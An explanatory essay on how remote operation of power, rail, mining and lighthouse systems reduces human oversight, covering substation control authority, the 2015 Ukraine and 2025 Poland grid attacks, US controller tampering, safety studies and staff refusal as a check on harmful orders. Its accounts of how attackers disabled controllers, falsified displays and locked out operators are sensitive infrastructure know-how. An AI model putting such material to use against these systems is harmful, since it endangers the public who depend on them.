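# Loss of human oversight when critical systems are run remotely by a small number of operators

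## From staffed sites to remote control

Remote operation means running equipment by commands from another place, with few or no staff beside it. Power stations, substations, railways, lighthouses and mines have moved towards it over the past century, and ships and road vehicles are beginning to. Much of this equipment belongs to critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure quickly harms many people, such as electricity, water, transport and communications. Human oversight is the ability of people to see what a system is doing, judge it, and stop or correct it. Staff who worked beside the equipment provided this oversight as part of an ordinary shift. How much of it remains after they leave depends on who can still command the equipment and who can still stop it.

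### One command, from screen to breaker

A circuit breaker is a heavy switch that connects a power line to the grid or cuts it off. To open one in an empty substation, an operator in a control centre, where staff watch and command many remote sites, selects it on a screen and sends the order. The order travels over a telecommunications link, perhaps from another city, to a small computer in the substation called an intelligent electronic device. The device checks whether it should accept orders from that source. If so, it switches an electrical output and the breaker opens. *Benefits of Implementing Control Authority in Substation Automation Systems* (Corna and Oliveira, 2025) describes this process for substations that follow IEC 61850, the international standard for substation communications. Corna and Oliveira work for a manufacturer of such devices.

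Engineers call the check "control authority". An order can come from a panel close to the breaker (the bay level), the substation's own control room, or the remote centre. In the simplest setup, the device accepts orders from only one of these at a time, by default the remote centre. It then rejects an engineer's orders from the front panel until someone transfers authority. Turning a physical key at the breaker overrides this arrangement. The device then rejects every electronic order, including those from the substation's control room, and the breaker can be operated only by hand, which no setting can block. ManualsLib's *Apparatus control*, a manufacturer's manual, also ranks local control (running equipment from the site itself, without the remote link) highest and remote control lowest.

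When Corna and Oliveira tested the scheme with authority set at the bay level, the device carried out orders from its own display and from a nearby automatic controller. It refused orders from the control room, the remote centre and the automatic controllers at both. The lock therefore worked when set, but this was a vendor's test and does not measure how often crews in the field set it.

In the 1950s, operators staffed Los Angeles's electrical substations around the clock, according to *Early Station Operations*, a history of the city's electricity system by Water and Power Associates. Every hour they read and recorded the load on each transformer bank and feeder. They also watched transformers for overheating and tested a circuit after its protective relays had opened the breaker. A load dispatcher coordinated the system, but the station operators worked the switches. At dusk, for example,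 the operator at station 3 closed the streetlight breaker and telephoned the dispatcher to report "On at 3".

| Point in the chain | Staffed substation | Empty substation |
|---|---|---|
| Control centre | Dispatcher decides what to ask of the station | Operator decides and sends the order straight to the equipment |
| Communication link | Station operator hears the request and can question it | Nobody; the link carries the order |
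| Site controller | Station operator works the panel | Nobody until a crew arrives; the device applies its stored settings |
| Breaker | Station operator can work it by hand | A crew can turn the key or work it by hand, after the drive |

### Operational technology and the empty site

Operational technology consists of the computers and controllers that operate physical equipment such as breakers, valves and turbines. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes the basic unit of these systems as a loop in which a sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator (a valve, motor or breaker) changes the process. Some loops repeat within milliseconds, too fast for a person to perform, so even a fully staffed site may leave much of the work to machines.

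Owners run many sites from one place by adding a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. A server at the control centre polls each site at fixed intervals (NIST's examples are 5 and 60 seconds), displays the readings, and sends back commands or new targets. Controllers at the site run the local process, and many can act without instructions from the centre. The remote operator therefore supervises automatic controllers and sees only what someone chose to measure with a sensor.

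Staff usually still visit sites described as "unmanned". Most of Iceland's largest hydropower stations are on one river system in the highlands, and Palmason (2023) describes them as normally unmanned except during routine checks. Originally, a dispatch centre in Reykjavik received grouped alarms and passed them to operators on duty, who drove out to see what was wrong at stations up to 50 km from their base.

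Older equipment can have small features that work only if someone is on site. Control Global's *Remote operations require a different design mindset* (2026), a trade report sponsored by the automation supplier Yokogawa, gives an example from Javeed Mohammed, a control systems manager at the engineering firm Fluor Canada. He describes an air compressor whose alarm clears only when someone opens a panel and presses a reset button. Its designers assumed a person would be nearby, and Mohammed says safety studies have traditionally relied on human intervention too. Designers also have to decide whether a site should shut down, hand over to local staff or keep running on its own if it loses its remote link, as Polish wind and solar farms did during the attacks of December 2025.

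### Four arrangements

The controlling party is whoever can send commands that the equipment obeys, whether or not the law gives them that right. Four arrangements put different parties in that position, and many systems combine them.

When equipment is staffed on site, control is divided among the operators at each site. Into the early 1950s, Los Angeles had more than 1,000 operators in its substations and power houses, many of them running a small station alone. A mistake or bad decision by one of these lone operators affected only that station.

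In the next arrangement, one company runs all its own sites from one control centre. *Automatic substations* (Summerhayes, 1913) described a Detroit substation that its owners ran entirely from a distant station. Los Angeles began converting its attended distributing stations in the early 1950s, finished in the 1980s, and now controls them all from a single Energy Control Center. Other owners are only starting. In May 2026, RusHydro put three hydropower stations in the North Caucasus, with a combined capacity of 55.4 megawatts, under what www1.ru (2026) called Russia's first remote centre for a cascade of stations. The company kept a duplicate means of control.

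Equipment makers and aggregators can also control machines they don't own. An aggregator signs up many small owners' generators or batteries and runs them together as one plant. A manufacturer may keep a connection to machines it has sold so that it can diagnose faults and update software. NIST notes that field sites often have a separate remote connection for diagnostics and repair. Such a connection may also carry commands, depending on how the owner has configured it. A manufacturer with connections like this to thousands of owners' machines can reach more equipment than any of those owners. Solar inverters are the best-known case.

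Software can issue the commands itself. Automation on site is nearly as old as remote control, and Allen and Taylor (1915), in *Automatically controlled substations*, already distinguished the two. In an automatic substation, relays respond to the same circuit changes that an attendant would have watched for, without needing a distant operator. Automation now also runs at the control centre, as software. Corna and Oliveira describe a central controller that recloses breakers across the network after a fault, so operators don't have to close them one by one. The IEC 61850 standard gives each command a number for its origin, with separate values for a human operator and an automatic system at each level, so a substation device can distinguish between them.

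Road vehicles show how finely people and software can divide the work. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) distinguish remote driving, in which a distant person steers and brakes, from remote assistance, in which the vehicle's software drives and the person supplies information or approves a manoeuvre it proposes. In remote monitoring, the person only watches. Shi and colleagues consider only human operators but note that remote operation does not inherently require a human, which leaves the role open to AI systems.

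### Why owners made the change

The most obvious reason to automate staffed sites is to save money, mostly on wages. In 1974, 556 keepers looked after 276 lighthouses in UK waters, according to Hansard (1974), the record of the UK Parliament. The last six keepers at Trinity House, the lighthouse authority for England and Wales, finished their service on 26 November 1998, according to its *A fine farewell*. Theirs was the last manned lighthouse in the British Isles, according to The Independent, and Trinity House put the saving from automation at £5 million a year. Unstaffed lighthouses still need boats and technicians, and the number of support staff fell more slowly. Hansard (1994) shows that the Northern Lighthouse Board went from 231 keepers in 1985 to 87 in 1994, while the number of people who supplied and serviced its lights fell only from 225 to 163.

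Britain's railways have made a similar change on a larger scale. Network Rail, which owns the track and signals, wrote in Global Railway Review that more than 10,000 signal boxes in the 1900s had become around 800 locations. Network Rail Consulting's *Operating Strategy*, from about 2013, set targets of replacing these with 12 operating centres within 15 years, cutting frontline operations staff from 5,600 to fewer than 1,500, and saving £250 million a year. By November 2016, according to Network Rail (2016) in evidence to Parliament, the number of boxes had fallen from about 850 to about 680 in five years, partly because level crossings had closed.

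In hydropower, a centre in Oshawa, Ontario, took over the operation of eight plants with a total of 48 generating units. Hydropower & Dams' *Low cost operations centre for eight small hydro plants in Canada* reports that the project eliminated the need for local operations staff and paid for itself in under five years. In Water Power Magazine's *Beyond automation*, a team studying the same step found that round-the-clock operators were unnecessary only if the owner first modified the equipment and trained its staff. The team also had to work out who would watch for fires and intruders, and considered guards, cameras and an outside monitoring firm.

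Danger and distance are the other main reasons for remote control, and mining involves both. Rio Tinto runs 17 iron ore mines in the Pilbara region of Western Australia from Perth, about 1,500 km away. In the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*, the company's managing director for the mines says automation has made them significantly safer and about 15% more productive. He has an interest in saying so, but Robin Burgess-Limerick, a University of Queensland professor who has analysed incident reports to regulators, also speaks of a "step change" in safety. He is still concerned about screens that leave field staff unaware of what the machines are doing, controllers with too much work, and workers who step too close to a truck because they trust it to stop. In one serious incident, an autonomous train ran into a broken-down train that a crew was repairing, though the crew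 got clear in time. Automation also reduces long drives on remote roads, which carry their own risks. Rio Tinto says its driverless trains remove almost 1.5 million kilometres a year of road travel that used to take drivers to and from trains mid-journey.

Scarce expertise is another reason to run sites remotely. Control Global's report argues that a specialist at a central site can serve several plants, rather than only one from a local post.

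Centralisation can also improve coordination. Network Rail Consulting attributed 60% of all delay to reactionary delay, which spreads from one late train to others, and a signaller who can see a long stretch of line is better placed to contain it. Network Rail also claimed that bringing signallers into one room let supervisors watch their decisions, whereas signallers in remote boxes had worked alone. Centralisation therefore adds supervision of the operators while removing people from beside the equipment. Some local knowledge can move with the work. Before York took over signals from two nineteenth-century boxes in Middlesbrough, each York signaller did 72 hours of training and visited the old Middlesbrough box, according to RailUK's *Railway signals in Middlesbrough now controlled from York after successful reliability upgrade*.

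### Distance, headcount and ownership

Remote operation combines at least three changes that people often treat as one, although each has happened without the others. Operators move further from the equipment, fewer people run it, and fewer organisations control it.

Control can move off site without immediate job losses. The World Economic Forum's *The future of automated rail transport* (2014) predicted that driverless ore trains would eliminate the need for more than 500 drivers at Rio Tinto. The company has since told the BBC that nobody lost a job to automation, and that truck drivers became controllers in Perth, 1,500 km from the mines, retrained on other machines or moved to mines that still needed them. This is the company's own account, and with about one controller for every 25 trucks, each truck needs less labour than before. A union coordinator in the Pilbara expects job losses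 eventually. Jobs in shipping may also move rather than disappear. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) describes automation as moving crew from ship to shore, where people must still monitor the vessels and sometimes take control.

Some sites lose their staff without coming under remote control. In 1990, the UK's general lighthouse authorities had 289 lighthouses, of which 58 had keepers, 73 were monitored from other bases, and 158 had neither (Hansard, 1990). If one of those 158 failed, the fault continued until someone noticed it, but nobody could misuse the light from a distance because it had no remote controls.

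Ownership can become concentrated while workers remain on site. In 1836 Parliament gave Trinity House compulsory powers to acquire all private lighthouses, which put many owners' lights under one body long before remote control existed. A century later, its lighthouses still employed 59 principal keepers and 144 assistants, according to Hansard (1938). Network Rail's plan instead concentrates the work, replacing hundreds of signal boxes with a dozen centres, while the same company keeps control of the signals.

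Distance, a smaller workforce and merged or transferred control each affect a different part of human oversight. Distance limits what operators can see and how soon they can reach the equipment. A smaller workforce means that fewer people have to cooperate for an order to be carried out. When organisations merge or hand over control, fewer independent parties can notice a problem and object. Trinity House eventually went through all three changes. When it retired the Royal Sovereign lighthouse in the English Channel, its director of operations turned off the light from a planning centre in Harwich, according to Trinity House's *Royal Sovereign Lighthouse*. A ship had already laid four buoys to mark the hazard, and a field team flew out to the tower the next day.

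## What people on site notice and repair

Unlike a remote operator, staff beside a machine can observe it without relying on the remote display, for example by hearing a pump stop or reading a gauge on a pipe. When remote commands fail, they can also switch the machine by hand, restart its controller or replace a part. Staff can refuse an order too, but observation and repair matter even when everyone agrees on what the equipment should do.

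Attacks on power systems in Poland and Ukraine reveal more about how people on site notice and repair problems than ordinary days do, because on an ordinary day the display is usually right and the commands usually work. In both countries, intruders stopped equipment or cut it off from its remote operators, and people had to restore it.

### Poland, 29 December 2025

Attackers struck Poland's energy sector during the morning and afternoon of 29 December 2025, in cold weather and snowstorms. According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, their targets included at least 30 wind and solar farms and a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska is part of one of Poland's three national teams that handle computer security incidents.

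Each farm joins the grid at a substation, which typically has no staff. The attackers damaged the controllers that connected these substations to the regional grid companies. The companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating. At some substations, the attackers also wiped the on-site computer that displays the substation's condition, so a visiting technician would have had to read the equipment itself. In two cases they disabled protection relays, which detect and isolate electrical faults.

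Poland's national grid operator saw no effect on grid stability, and analyses indicated that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating. CERT Polska still warns that the attackers had enough access to put the farms' generation at risk.

The attackers disrupted production more at a smaller heat and power plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 residents. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the plant lost its steam turbine and process-water treatment system at about 7:00 a.m. Staff told investigators that the controllers had stopped and that a password prevented anyone from restarting or reprogramming them. Operators began recovery at about 7:30, resetting the controllers to factory settings and reloading the control programs from backups. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

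CERT Polska credits the operators' prompt response. It does not say how many people were at the plant, how they noticed the stoppage or exactly how long the turbine was off. Hot water already in the pipes and electricity from the rest of the grid may also have protected customers for a while, but neither would have restarted the turbine. The controllers no longer accepted normal commands, so somebody had to reset them, which usually means working at the device itself.

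The same staff could see what had stopped but got the cause wrong. Contractors were doing maintenance at the plant that day, and staff assumed that one of the contractors' engineers had made a mistake. They reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska, a team elsewhere that could compare many sites, knew about the other attacks and treated this stoppage as a possible attack too, which further analysis confirmed.

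Staff who mistakenly blamed a contractor had no reason to expect someone to stop the controllers again. This could have had serious consequences, because the intruder remained active in the plant's network until about 10:10, more than two and a half hours after the recovery began. The staff's resets also erased the controllers' logs, which left investigators with less evidence.

The attackers did different things at the unstaffed farms, which lost contact, and at the staffed plant, which recovered, so the different outcomes may not be due to staffing.

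| Site | What the attackers did | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Cut contact and remote control | Generation did not depend on the damaged controllers |
| Smaller heat and power plant | Stopped the turbine and water treatment | Operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs |
| Large heat and power plant | Tried to destroy data across the company's network | Security software detected the attack and blocked it |

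The staffed plant lost more production than the unstaffed farms. At the large plant, software determined the outcome, regardless of who was on shift. A controlled comparison would need similar staffed and unstaffed sites, the same damage at each, and a record of how long each took to recover. The Polish attacks don't provide that comparison, but they do show that operators restored a plant after its controllers had stopped responding to normal commands.

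### Ukraine, December 2015

The 2015 attack in Ukraine shows more about repair, because the attackers did cut people's power. On 23 December 2015 they opened breakers at more than 50 substations belonging to three regional electricity companies. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022).

The companies had people on duty in their control rooms, but this did not prevent the outage. At one company, operators saw the cursors on their own screens move and open the breakers. Staff "watched helplessly" (Sobczak and Behr, 2016, *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*). The attackers also disabled devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could not close the breakers again from their desks.

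Crews restored power by going out to the substations. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation that analysed the attack, describes them switching the equipment from automatic to manual and reclosing the breakers by hand. It says power was restored in three to six hours, depending on the area. One company, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations at about 3:35 p.m., which cut power to 80,000 customers, and had reconnected them all by 6:56 p.m.

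Much of this evidence comes from the people involved. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, is based on interviews at six Ukrainian organisations. The visiting US team could not independently examine the technical evidence. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, also drew on malware samples and private investigators' work, and rated the attack as confirmed.

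The crews who reclosed the breakers in Ukraine travelled to the substations after the power went out. The case is therefore evidence for having capable people within reach, but much weaker evidence for keeping an attendant at every site. Recovery time also depends heavily on the number of crews. If driving to a substation and reclosing its breakers takes an hour, ten crews could restore 50 substations in about five hours, while two crews would need about 25 hours. An owner that cuts its field staff after automating may not notice the difference for years, because a normal fault affects only one or two sites at a time.

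Power was restored, but the attackers had damaged some field devices beyond recovery. Idaho National Laboratory notes that more than two months later the companies still could not operate the breakers remotely and were running substations by hand. SANS warns that running a network without its automated control centre is risky, and that utilities more reliant on automation might be unable to restore large areas by hand. Manual skills also fade when people rarely use them.

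There is also a case for the opposite lesson. SANS and E-ISAC point out that automation made these companies attractive targets, because it let someone open breakers at many substations from a distance. The crews were repairing harm that remote control had made possible. Their task was also limited, because the outage affected only a small share of Ukraine's electricity users. A few hours' work at 50 substations does not show that the same companies could have coped with 500.

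Customers who ring to say that their lights are out also give the company information that doesn't depend on its control-room screens. The attackers put Kyivoblenergo's call centre out of action for three hours, so the company lost this source of information just when it needed it.

### When the display is wrong

In Poland and Ukraine the damage was obvious because a turbine stopped or the lights went out, but a false display can hide a problem. Six US agencies warned of this on 7 April 2026 in the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Programmable logic controllers are small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves.

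According to the advisory, a group affiliated with Iran had been disrupting these controllers since at least March 2026. Its targets included water systems, energy companies and local government. The group also altered the data on operators' screens. In a few cases, the attacks disrupted the victims' operations and caused financial losses.

The FBI and its partner agencies added on 22 July that some of the changes had disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe condition without warning to operators. At one victim, the altered controller kept its ordinary functions but overrode some instructions that held the process within safe limits.

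Suppose a tank is 95% full, but an altered controller causes the display to show 60%. A remote operator who trusts the display will keep pumping. A worker beside the tank can look at a level gauge, see the difference and close the inlet valve by hand. An operator in the plant's control room may be only 100 metres away, but will make the same mistake as the remote operator if both rooms get their readings from that controller. The worker at the tank will also make this mistake if the "local" gauge is another screen fed by the same controller.

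Being on site helps only if it provides a separate source of information. An owner could get some of this information without permanent staff, by installing a second sensor with its own communication link or sending someone each day with a test kit. A daily visit would catch a false reading that lasts a week, but probably not one that lasts an hour.

In the advisory, the agencies make the case for independent observation, but they do not prove that on-site staff provide it or describe a worker catching a false reading at the equipment. *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, notes that the agencies documented no catastrophic physical failure. The article does describe the operator's problem well, which is to establish both what the machine is doing and whether the display can be believed.

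The agencies recommend using a physical switch, found on some controllers, that prevents anyone from changing the program remotely when it is set to "run". Someone on site has to turn the switch before and after each update. At a staffed plant this takes a short walk, but the owner of 200 empty pumping stations has to send a technician to each one, and may be tempted to leave the switches in the remote position. The technician also has to check the program before setting the switch to "run", because otherwise it will lock in any changes an intruder has already made.

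### Faults that staff cannot see or fix

People on site would struggle to notice that a pump's shutdown logic has been disabled. A worker standing beside the pump would hear it running normally and see the correct pressure on the gauge. The fault appears only when the pressure rises and the pump fails to stop. The worker may then have time to press a manual stop button, if the pump has one.

To find the fault earlier, someone has to compare the controller's program with a trusted copy, as the US agencies advise. Years of experience with the sound of the pump don't help with this, and an engineer with the right software and secure access might do it just as well from another city.

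CERT Polska's account gives no sign that anyone at the smaller Polish plant noticed the intruder there either. The intruder first entered the network on 18 December, 11 days before the turbine stopped, and explored it on a Sunday and on Christmas Day. Running machinery looks the same whether or not an intruder is reading data from its controllers. Software that monitors network traffic is more likely to detect an intrusion. Security software caught the final attack at the large Polish plant, though earlier signs of intrusion went back months.

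Staff can also stop noticing problems in plain view. In Help Net Security's *The energy sector's OT cybersecurity talent is retiring*, the consultant Marco Ayala describes plants where people no longer notice unlocked panels or "temporary" network connections that have been in place for a year or more. When he raised this at one site, he was told that it had run that way for several years without an issue. A visitor may be more likely to notice such problems than someone who passes them every day.

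People on site can see some faults that they cannot repair. At the smaller Polish plant, staff reset a controller whose stored data the intruder had damaged, but it still would not start. The Ukrainian crews could not fix their ruined communication devices either, but they could still operate the breakers by hand. If a machine has no manual mode, or needs corrections every few milliseconds, a worker without a spare part can at best shut it down safely.

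On-site staff have an advantage in noticing physical effects and in getting equipment running when they can bypass a failed control system by hand. This advantage is much smaller when the problem is a hidden change to software, which is a growing part of what can go wrong.

### Safety studies that assume someone is nearby

A plant's safety study lists what could go wrong, estimates how often it would happen, and counts the safeguards that would prevent harm. Mohammed of Fluor Canada noted that one of these safeguards is often a person. If the owner later removes the people from the site, the study still counts a safeguard that no longer exists.

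A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a stuck valve would make a chemical tank overflow once every 10 years if nobody intervened. The study assumes that an operator will hear the alarm and close another valve by hand nine times out of 10. The expected rate of overflow is then:

1 in 10 years × 1/10 = 1 in 100 years

Now suppose the tank overflows 20 minutes after the alarm. An operator on site can walk to the valve in five minutes. A duty operator based 50 km away, as some in Iceland were, needs 50 minutes at 60 km/h. The alarm and valve still work, but the operator arrives half an hour after the overflow, so the expected rate returns to one overflow every 10 years.

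An owner can replace this safeguard by fitting a motor to the valve so that the control centre can close it, or by adding an automatic shutdown. Either might respond faster than a person. But if the motorised valve uses the same communication link as the alarm, a failure of that link disables both. An automatic shutdown also depends on the kind of logic that attackers disabled in the US cases. The new study has to consider these shared weaknesses, which a worker closing the valve by hand did not have.

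Removing staff can also make a site safer in one respect, because nobody is there to be hurt. A tank overflow that would have injured two workers may now damage only the floor. At a remote mine, this benefit could outweigh the loss of a safeguard. It matters less at a water plant or a chemical store near houses, where the people at risk live off site. In either case, the old safety study will no longer describe the site once the staff leave, so the owner needs a new one before then.

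The new study should also cover deliberate misuse. CISA advises owners to prepare plans for safe operation or shutdown that assume the control system is actively working against them. This is a stricter test than a broken sensor, which does not also silence the alarm and lock out the operator. A Eurasia Review article points out that some equipment cannot stop safely at a moment's notice, so it needs carefully planned local behaviour for when the remote connection becomes untrustworthy. At an empty site, designers have to decide on that behaviour in advance.

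### Knowledge that leaves with the engineers

The smaller Polish plant recovered partly because it had usable backups of its control programs. A backup preserves a controller's instructions but may not include the reasons for them. Shankar Somasundaram, who runs Asimily, a company that inventories connected devices, told Help Net Security that he has seen plants where the engineer who understood a controller's settings had left long ago. Nobody could confirm that the backup was still correct, and during an outage staff had to work out how their own process functioned. Some recoveries took a few days longer than planned, and others took months longer.

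Somasundaram's company sells to these plants, and he gives no count of how often this happens, but the problem is plausible. An engineer may have lowered a pressure limit 15 years ago because one pipe vibrated above it, and never recorded the reason. While that engineer works at the plant, a colleague can ask about it. After the engineer retires, the limit looks like a mistake that someone should correct.

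Retirements would cause some of this loss even if every site stayed staffed. Help Net Security estimates that it takes 15 to 20 years to develop someone fluent in both control rooms and networks, and many of these people are close to retirement. Apu Pavithran, chief executive of the software company Hexnode, argues that owners should train replacements from inside the plant, because people gain real knowledge of a site on the job. Remote operation makes this harder, because when nobody works at the site, the owner has to create that experience through visits and exercises.

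Owners can preserve part of the knowledge by recording the reasons behind settings and by restoring a backup to a live controller before an emergency forces them to. Somasundaram says that backups never tested this way often behave unexpectedly. The US agencies add that staff should check a backup for malicious changes before loading it, which requires somebody who can tell a strange but correct setting from a harmful one.

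When the owner no longer has someone who can make the repair, it depends on an outsider. Somasundaram says critical systems often need the original manufacturer or installer at the plant before they can restart safely. A recovery plan may assume that a phone call will be enough, when the owner will actually have to wait two weeks for someone to fly in.

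## Staff refusal as a check on orders

The crews in Poland and Ukraine were repairing damage by intruders, and their employers wanted it repaired too. Staff can also matter when the employer's own order is the problem. An operator's refusal to carry out an order is a check only if the order can't be carried out without that operator. A Los Angeles dispatcher, for example, once had to rely on station operators to carry out orders.

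Strikes and failed coups show most clearly what refusal can do, because many people stopped cooperating at once and the effects were public.

### Rulers and their helpers

In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, Gene Sharp (1990) argued that rulers have no power of their own and depend on people to accept their authority, obey them, provide skills, and run the economy, communications and transport. Threats don't remove this dependence, because police and soldiers have to agree to carry them out. Punishment doesn't get the work done either. If a company sacks an operator for refusing to open a valve, the valve stays closed until the company finds someone else to open it.

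The review essay *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* uses the term "consent theory of power" for the idea that rulers depend on the consent of the people they rule, and it counts passive acquiescence as a form of consent. For infrastructure, the distinction between acquiescence and active help is useful, because an order to black out a city needs active help from whoever works the breakers but only acquiescence from everyone else. Remote control greatly reduces the number of people whose active help is needed.

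Sharp also claimed that rulers need more help as their control becomes more extensive and detailed. That fits a city with an operator at every substation, but much less so one where a single control centre can switch every station, because the centre has more detailed control with fewer operators. The centre needs new helpers, such as programmers, telecommunications technicians and repair crews, but perhaps only every few weeks, so their refusal would come too late to stop an order that takes effect in seconds.

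In this theory, one person's refusal is rarely enough. Sharp wrote that non-cooperation has to be widespread and continue under repression. Where people have no independent organisations, such as unions or local governments, a ruler can deal with them one by one. The lone operator of a small Los Angeles station controlled the switch but had no colleague in the room to back a refusal.

Sharp and Jenkins argue in *The Anti-Coup* that coups sometimes fail because civil servants and other state employees won't work for the new rulers, who then hold the government's buildings without controlling the state. Losing a control centre is more dangerous than losing a ministry, because someone who seizes a working control centre and has valid log-ins can operate the equipment directly, without needing officials to carry out decisions.

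Sharp and Jenkins add that people who expect resistance may not attempt a coup. The prospect of refusal could therefore protect a system even if nobody there has ever refused an order. An owner who counts past refusals before cutting staff would miss this protection.

### Coal, oil and the workers in between

Some groups of workers have far more power than others when they stop work. In *Carbon democracy*, Timothy Mitchell (2009) explained this difference by how fuel moves. In the late nineteenth century, huge amounts of energy travelled from a few coalfields along narrow routes of railways, canals and docks. Workers concentrated at the junctions could slow or cut off the supply to whole cities. Miners typically worked underground in pairs, with little supervision, and decided for themselves where to cut. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often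 as the average for major industries.

In Mitchell's account, oil gave workers less leverage. Underground pressure pushes it to the surface, so it takes fewer people to produce the same energy, and they work above ground where managers can watch them. Pumps and pipelines replace railway crews. An official of the time said that a single cotton mill in Tripoli, Lebanon, employed four times as many people as the oil terminal and refinery together. Tankers often left port without a final destination, so companies could send oil from elsewhere if a strike closed one source. Mitchell compares this network to an electrical grid, in which energy can flow around a blockage.

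He argues from this that the threat of coal strikes helped push owners into accepting welfare programmes and universal suffrage. After the Second World War, in his account, American planners helped convert western Europe from coal to oil, partly to weaken its miners.

The French historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz rejects much of this story in a 2024 history of energy. As Dunlap (2025) summarises the criticism, Mitchell compares coal and oil at different moments in their histories and neglects the international coal trade, which was still larger than the oil trade in the 1950s. Fressoz says that the army, redundancies and foreign coal, rather than oil, defeated the miners. Pirani (2025) stresses Fressoz's further argument that oil never replaced coal. Drilling for oil, shipping it and building cars to burn it all required steel from coal-fired furnaces. Both reviewers admire Fressoz's book, and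 neither tests his criticisms independently.

If imported coal helped to break strikes, then owners could reroute coal too. This weakens the contrast between the fuels but supports the underlying idea that a strike loses force when the owner has another supply.

Iran is a harder case for Mitchell because its oil workers did organise on a huge scale. In *Oil, labour and revolution in Iran*, Jafari (2018) reconstructed their strikes from secret-police reports, workers' publications and interviews with 20 oil workers. The Shah had survived mass demonstrations since January 1978, but the oil strikes, from September 1978 to February 1979, paralysed the state and opened the way for the insurrection that overthrew him. *Linkages of oil and politics* (2019) argues that strikes on this scale cast doubt on the generalisation about oil. It also points out that the workers failed to create an independent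 organisation, a failure that the physical properties of oil cannot explain.

Coal did not reliably give workers political power either. The Toynbee Prize Foundation (2024) contrasts Mitchell with the historian Seow, who found little democratic potential in Manchuria's coal industry despite 26 major strikes between 1914 and 1930.

Mitchell's article describes how oil workers in Iraq shut down K3, a pumping station at the choke point where the pipeline from Kirkuk divided, during an uprising in 1948. K3 also supplied fuel to other pumping stations, and the union posted guards to keep any from leaving. The stoppage lasted two weeks, until the company surrounded the station with machine guns and armoured cars and cut off the strikers' food. Communist organisers had also concentrated on the country's main railway workshops, where a stoppage by repair staff would have halted every train within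 10 to 15 days. Signallers or drivers could have stopped the railway far sooner.

At Haifa, by contrast, the strikers worked at important sites, but the authorities could replace them. When a strike threatened the refinery, port and railway in 1936, the British brought in naval engineers to run the trains and other workers to run the port and refinery.

The type of fuel seems to matter less than whether the owner can find another route or another crew. Remote operation changes both. A driverless metro line can keep running through a drivers' strike, but the few people in its control room may now be in a position like that of the workers at K3, because the whole line may stop if they all walk out. Centralisation can therefore give each remaining operator more leverage, but it can also leave the owner with fewer people to persuade, pay or replace.

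### Berlin, March 1920

On 13 March 1920, a naval brigade marched into Berlin, and Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing banking official, declared himself chancellor of Germany. The elected government fled. Kapp gave up on 17 March, and people often cite his failure as proof that a regime cannot rule without cooperation.

The first refusal of the 1920 Kapp Putsch helped Kapp. Brecht (1966), in *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920 (Retrospective Account, 1966)*, recalls that the defence minister asked his generals to act against the approaching brigade. All but one advised against it, arguing that the German army does not shoot at the German army, and their refusal left the elected cabinet undefended.

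Brecht, a senior official in the Chancellery, was one of those who later refused. He remembered how unconvincing government decrees had looked without an official stamp, so he put the Chancellery's metal stamps in his overcoat. A man then arrived with two soldiers carrying hand grenades and asked whether he would work for Kapp. Brecht replied that he had sworn to uphold the constitution, and left with the stamps.

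The Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, refused to pay the new rulers, according to GHDI, an online collection of German historical documents. Kapp's request for ten million marks lacked an authorised signature because the senior ministry officials had all refused to sign, and the cashier would not accept Kapp's own. Meanwhile, the Social Democrats in the fleeing government had called a general strike. By 15 March it had stopped Berlin's traffic and cut off electricity, gas and water, which hurt the public as well as Kapp.

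Brecht credits the collapse of Kapp's coup equally to the shallowness of the plot, the resistance of the working classes and the loyalty of most senior ministry officials. He was one of those officials, so he had some reason to rate their part highly. Officials in the eastern provinces sided with Kapp. All three causes operated in the same few days, so nobody can say whether the officials' refusals would have defeated a better-prepared coup.

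The officials also had an easier choice than many operators would, because the lawful president and chancellor were still free and telling them to resist. Brecht notes that 12 years later the president himself appointed the new chancellors, Papen and then Hitler. Most ministry officials supported the president on both occasions. If that is right, their refusal depended more on who had the legal right to give orders than on what the orders would do. An operator may have no such reason to refuse a harmful order that comes through the usual channel from a manager with valid authority, or a forged order that looks valid.

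Workers can also use their power against an elected government, as the generals had on the first night. The introduction to Brecht's account says that the trade unions and a left-wing party continued the strike until 22 March to press political demands, and that this ultimately weakened the democratic government they had just helped to save. People who can stop a country's power and water have a veto, which they may use for good or bad reasons.

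### How many people have to agree

A simple model shows why the number of staff might matter. Suppose a harmful order needs n people, and each would refuse it with probability q, regardless of what the others do. The chance that everyone obeys is (1 − q)^n, so:

chance of at least one refusal = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If each person independently has a 5% chance of refusing an order, the chance that at least one refuses is about 87% with 40 people and 14% with three. The 5% is only an illustration, and the true figure would vary greatly with the order. When the German defence minister asked his generals to fire on fellow soldiers, nearly all of them refused.

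The result also depends on assumptions that often fail. The table shows how likely refusals are to stop the order, with one assumption changed at a time.

| Assumption | 40 people | Three people |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone, and a single refusal stops the order | 87% | 14% |
| Half the time, a shared briefing persuades everyone to obey | 49% | 14% |
| The owner can manage without four of the 40, or one of the three | 5% | 0.7% |
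| Screening reduces each person's chance of refusing to 1% | 33% | 3% |

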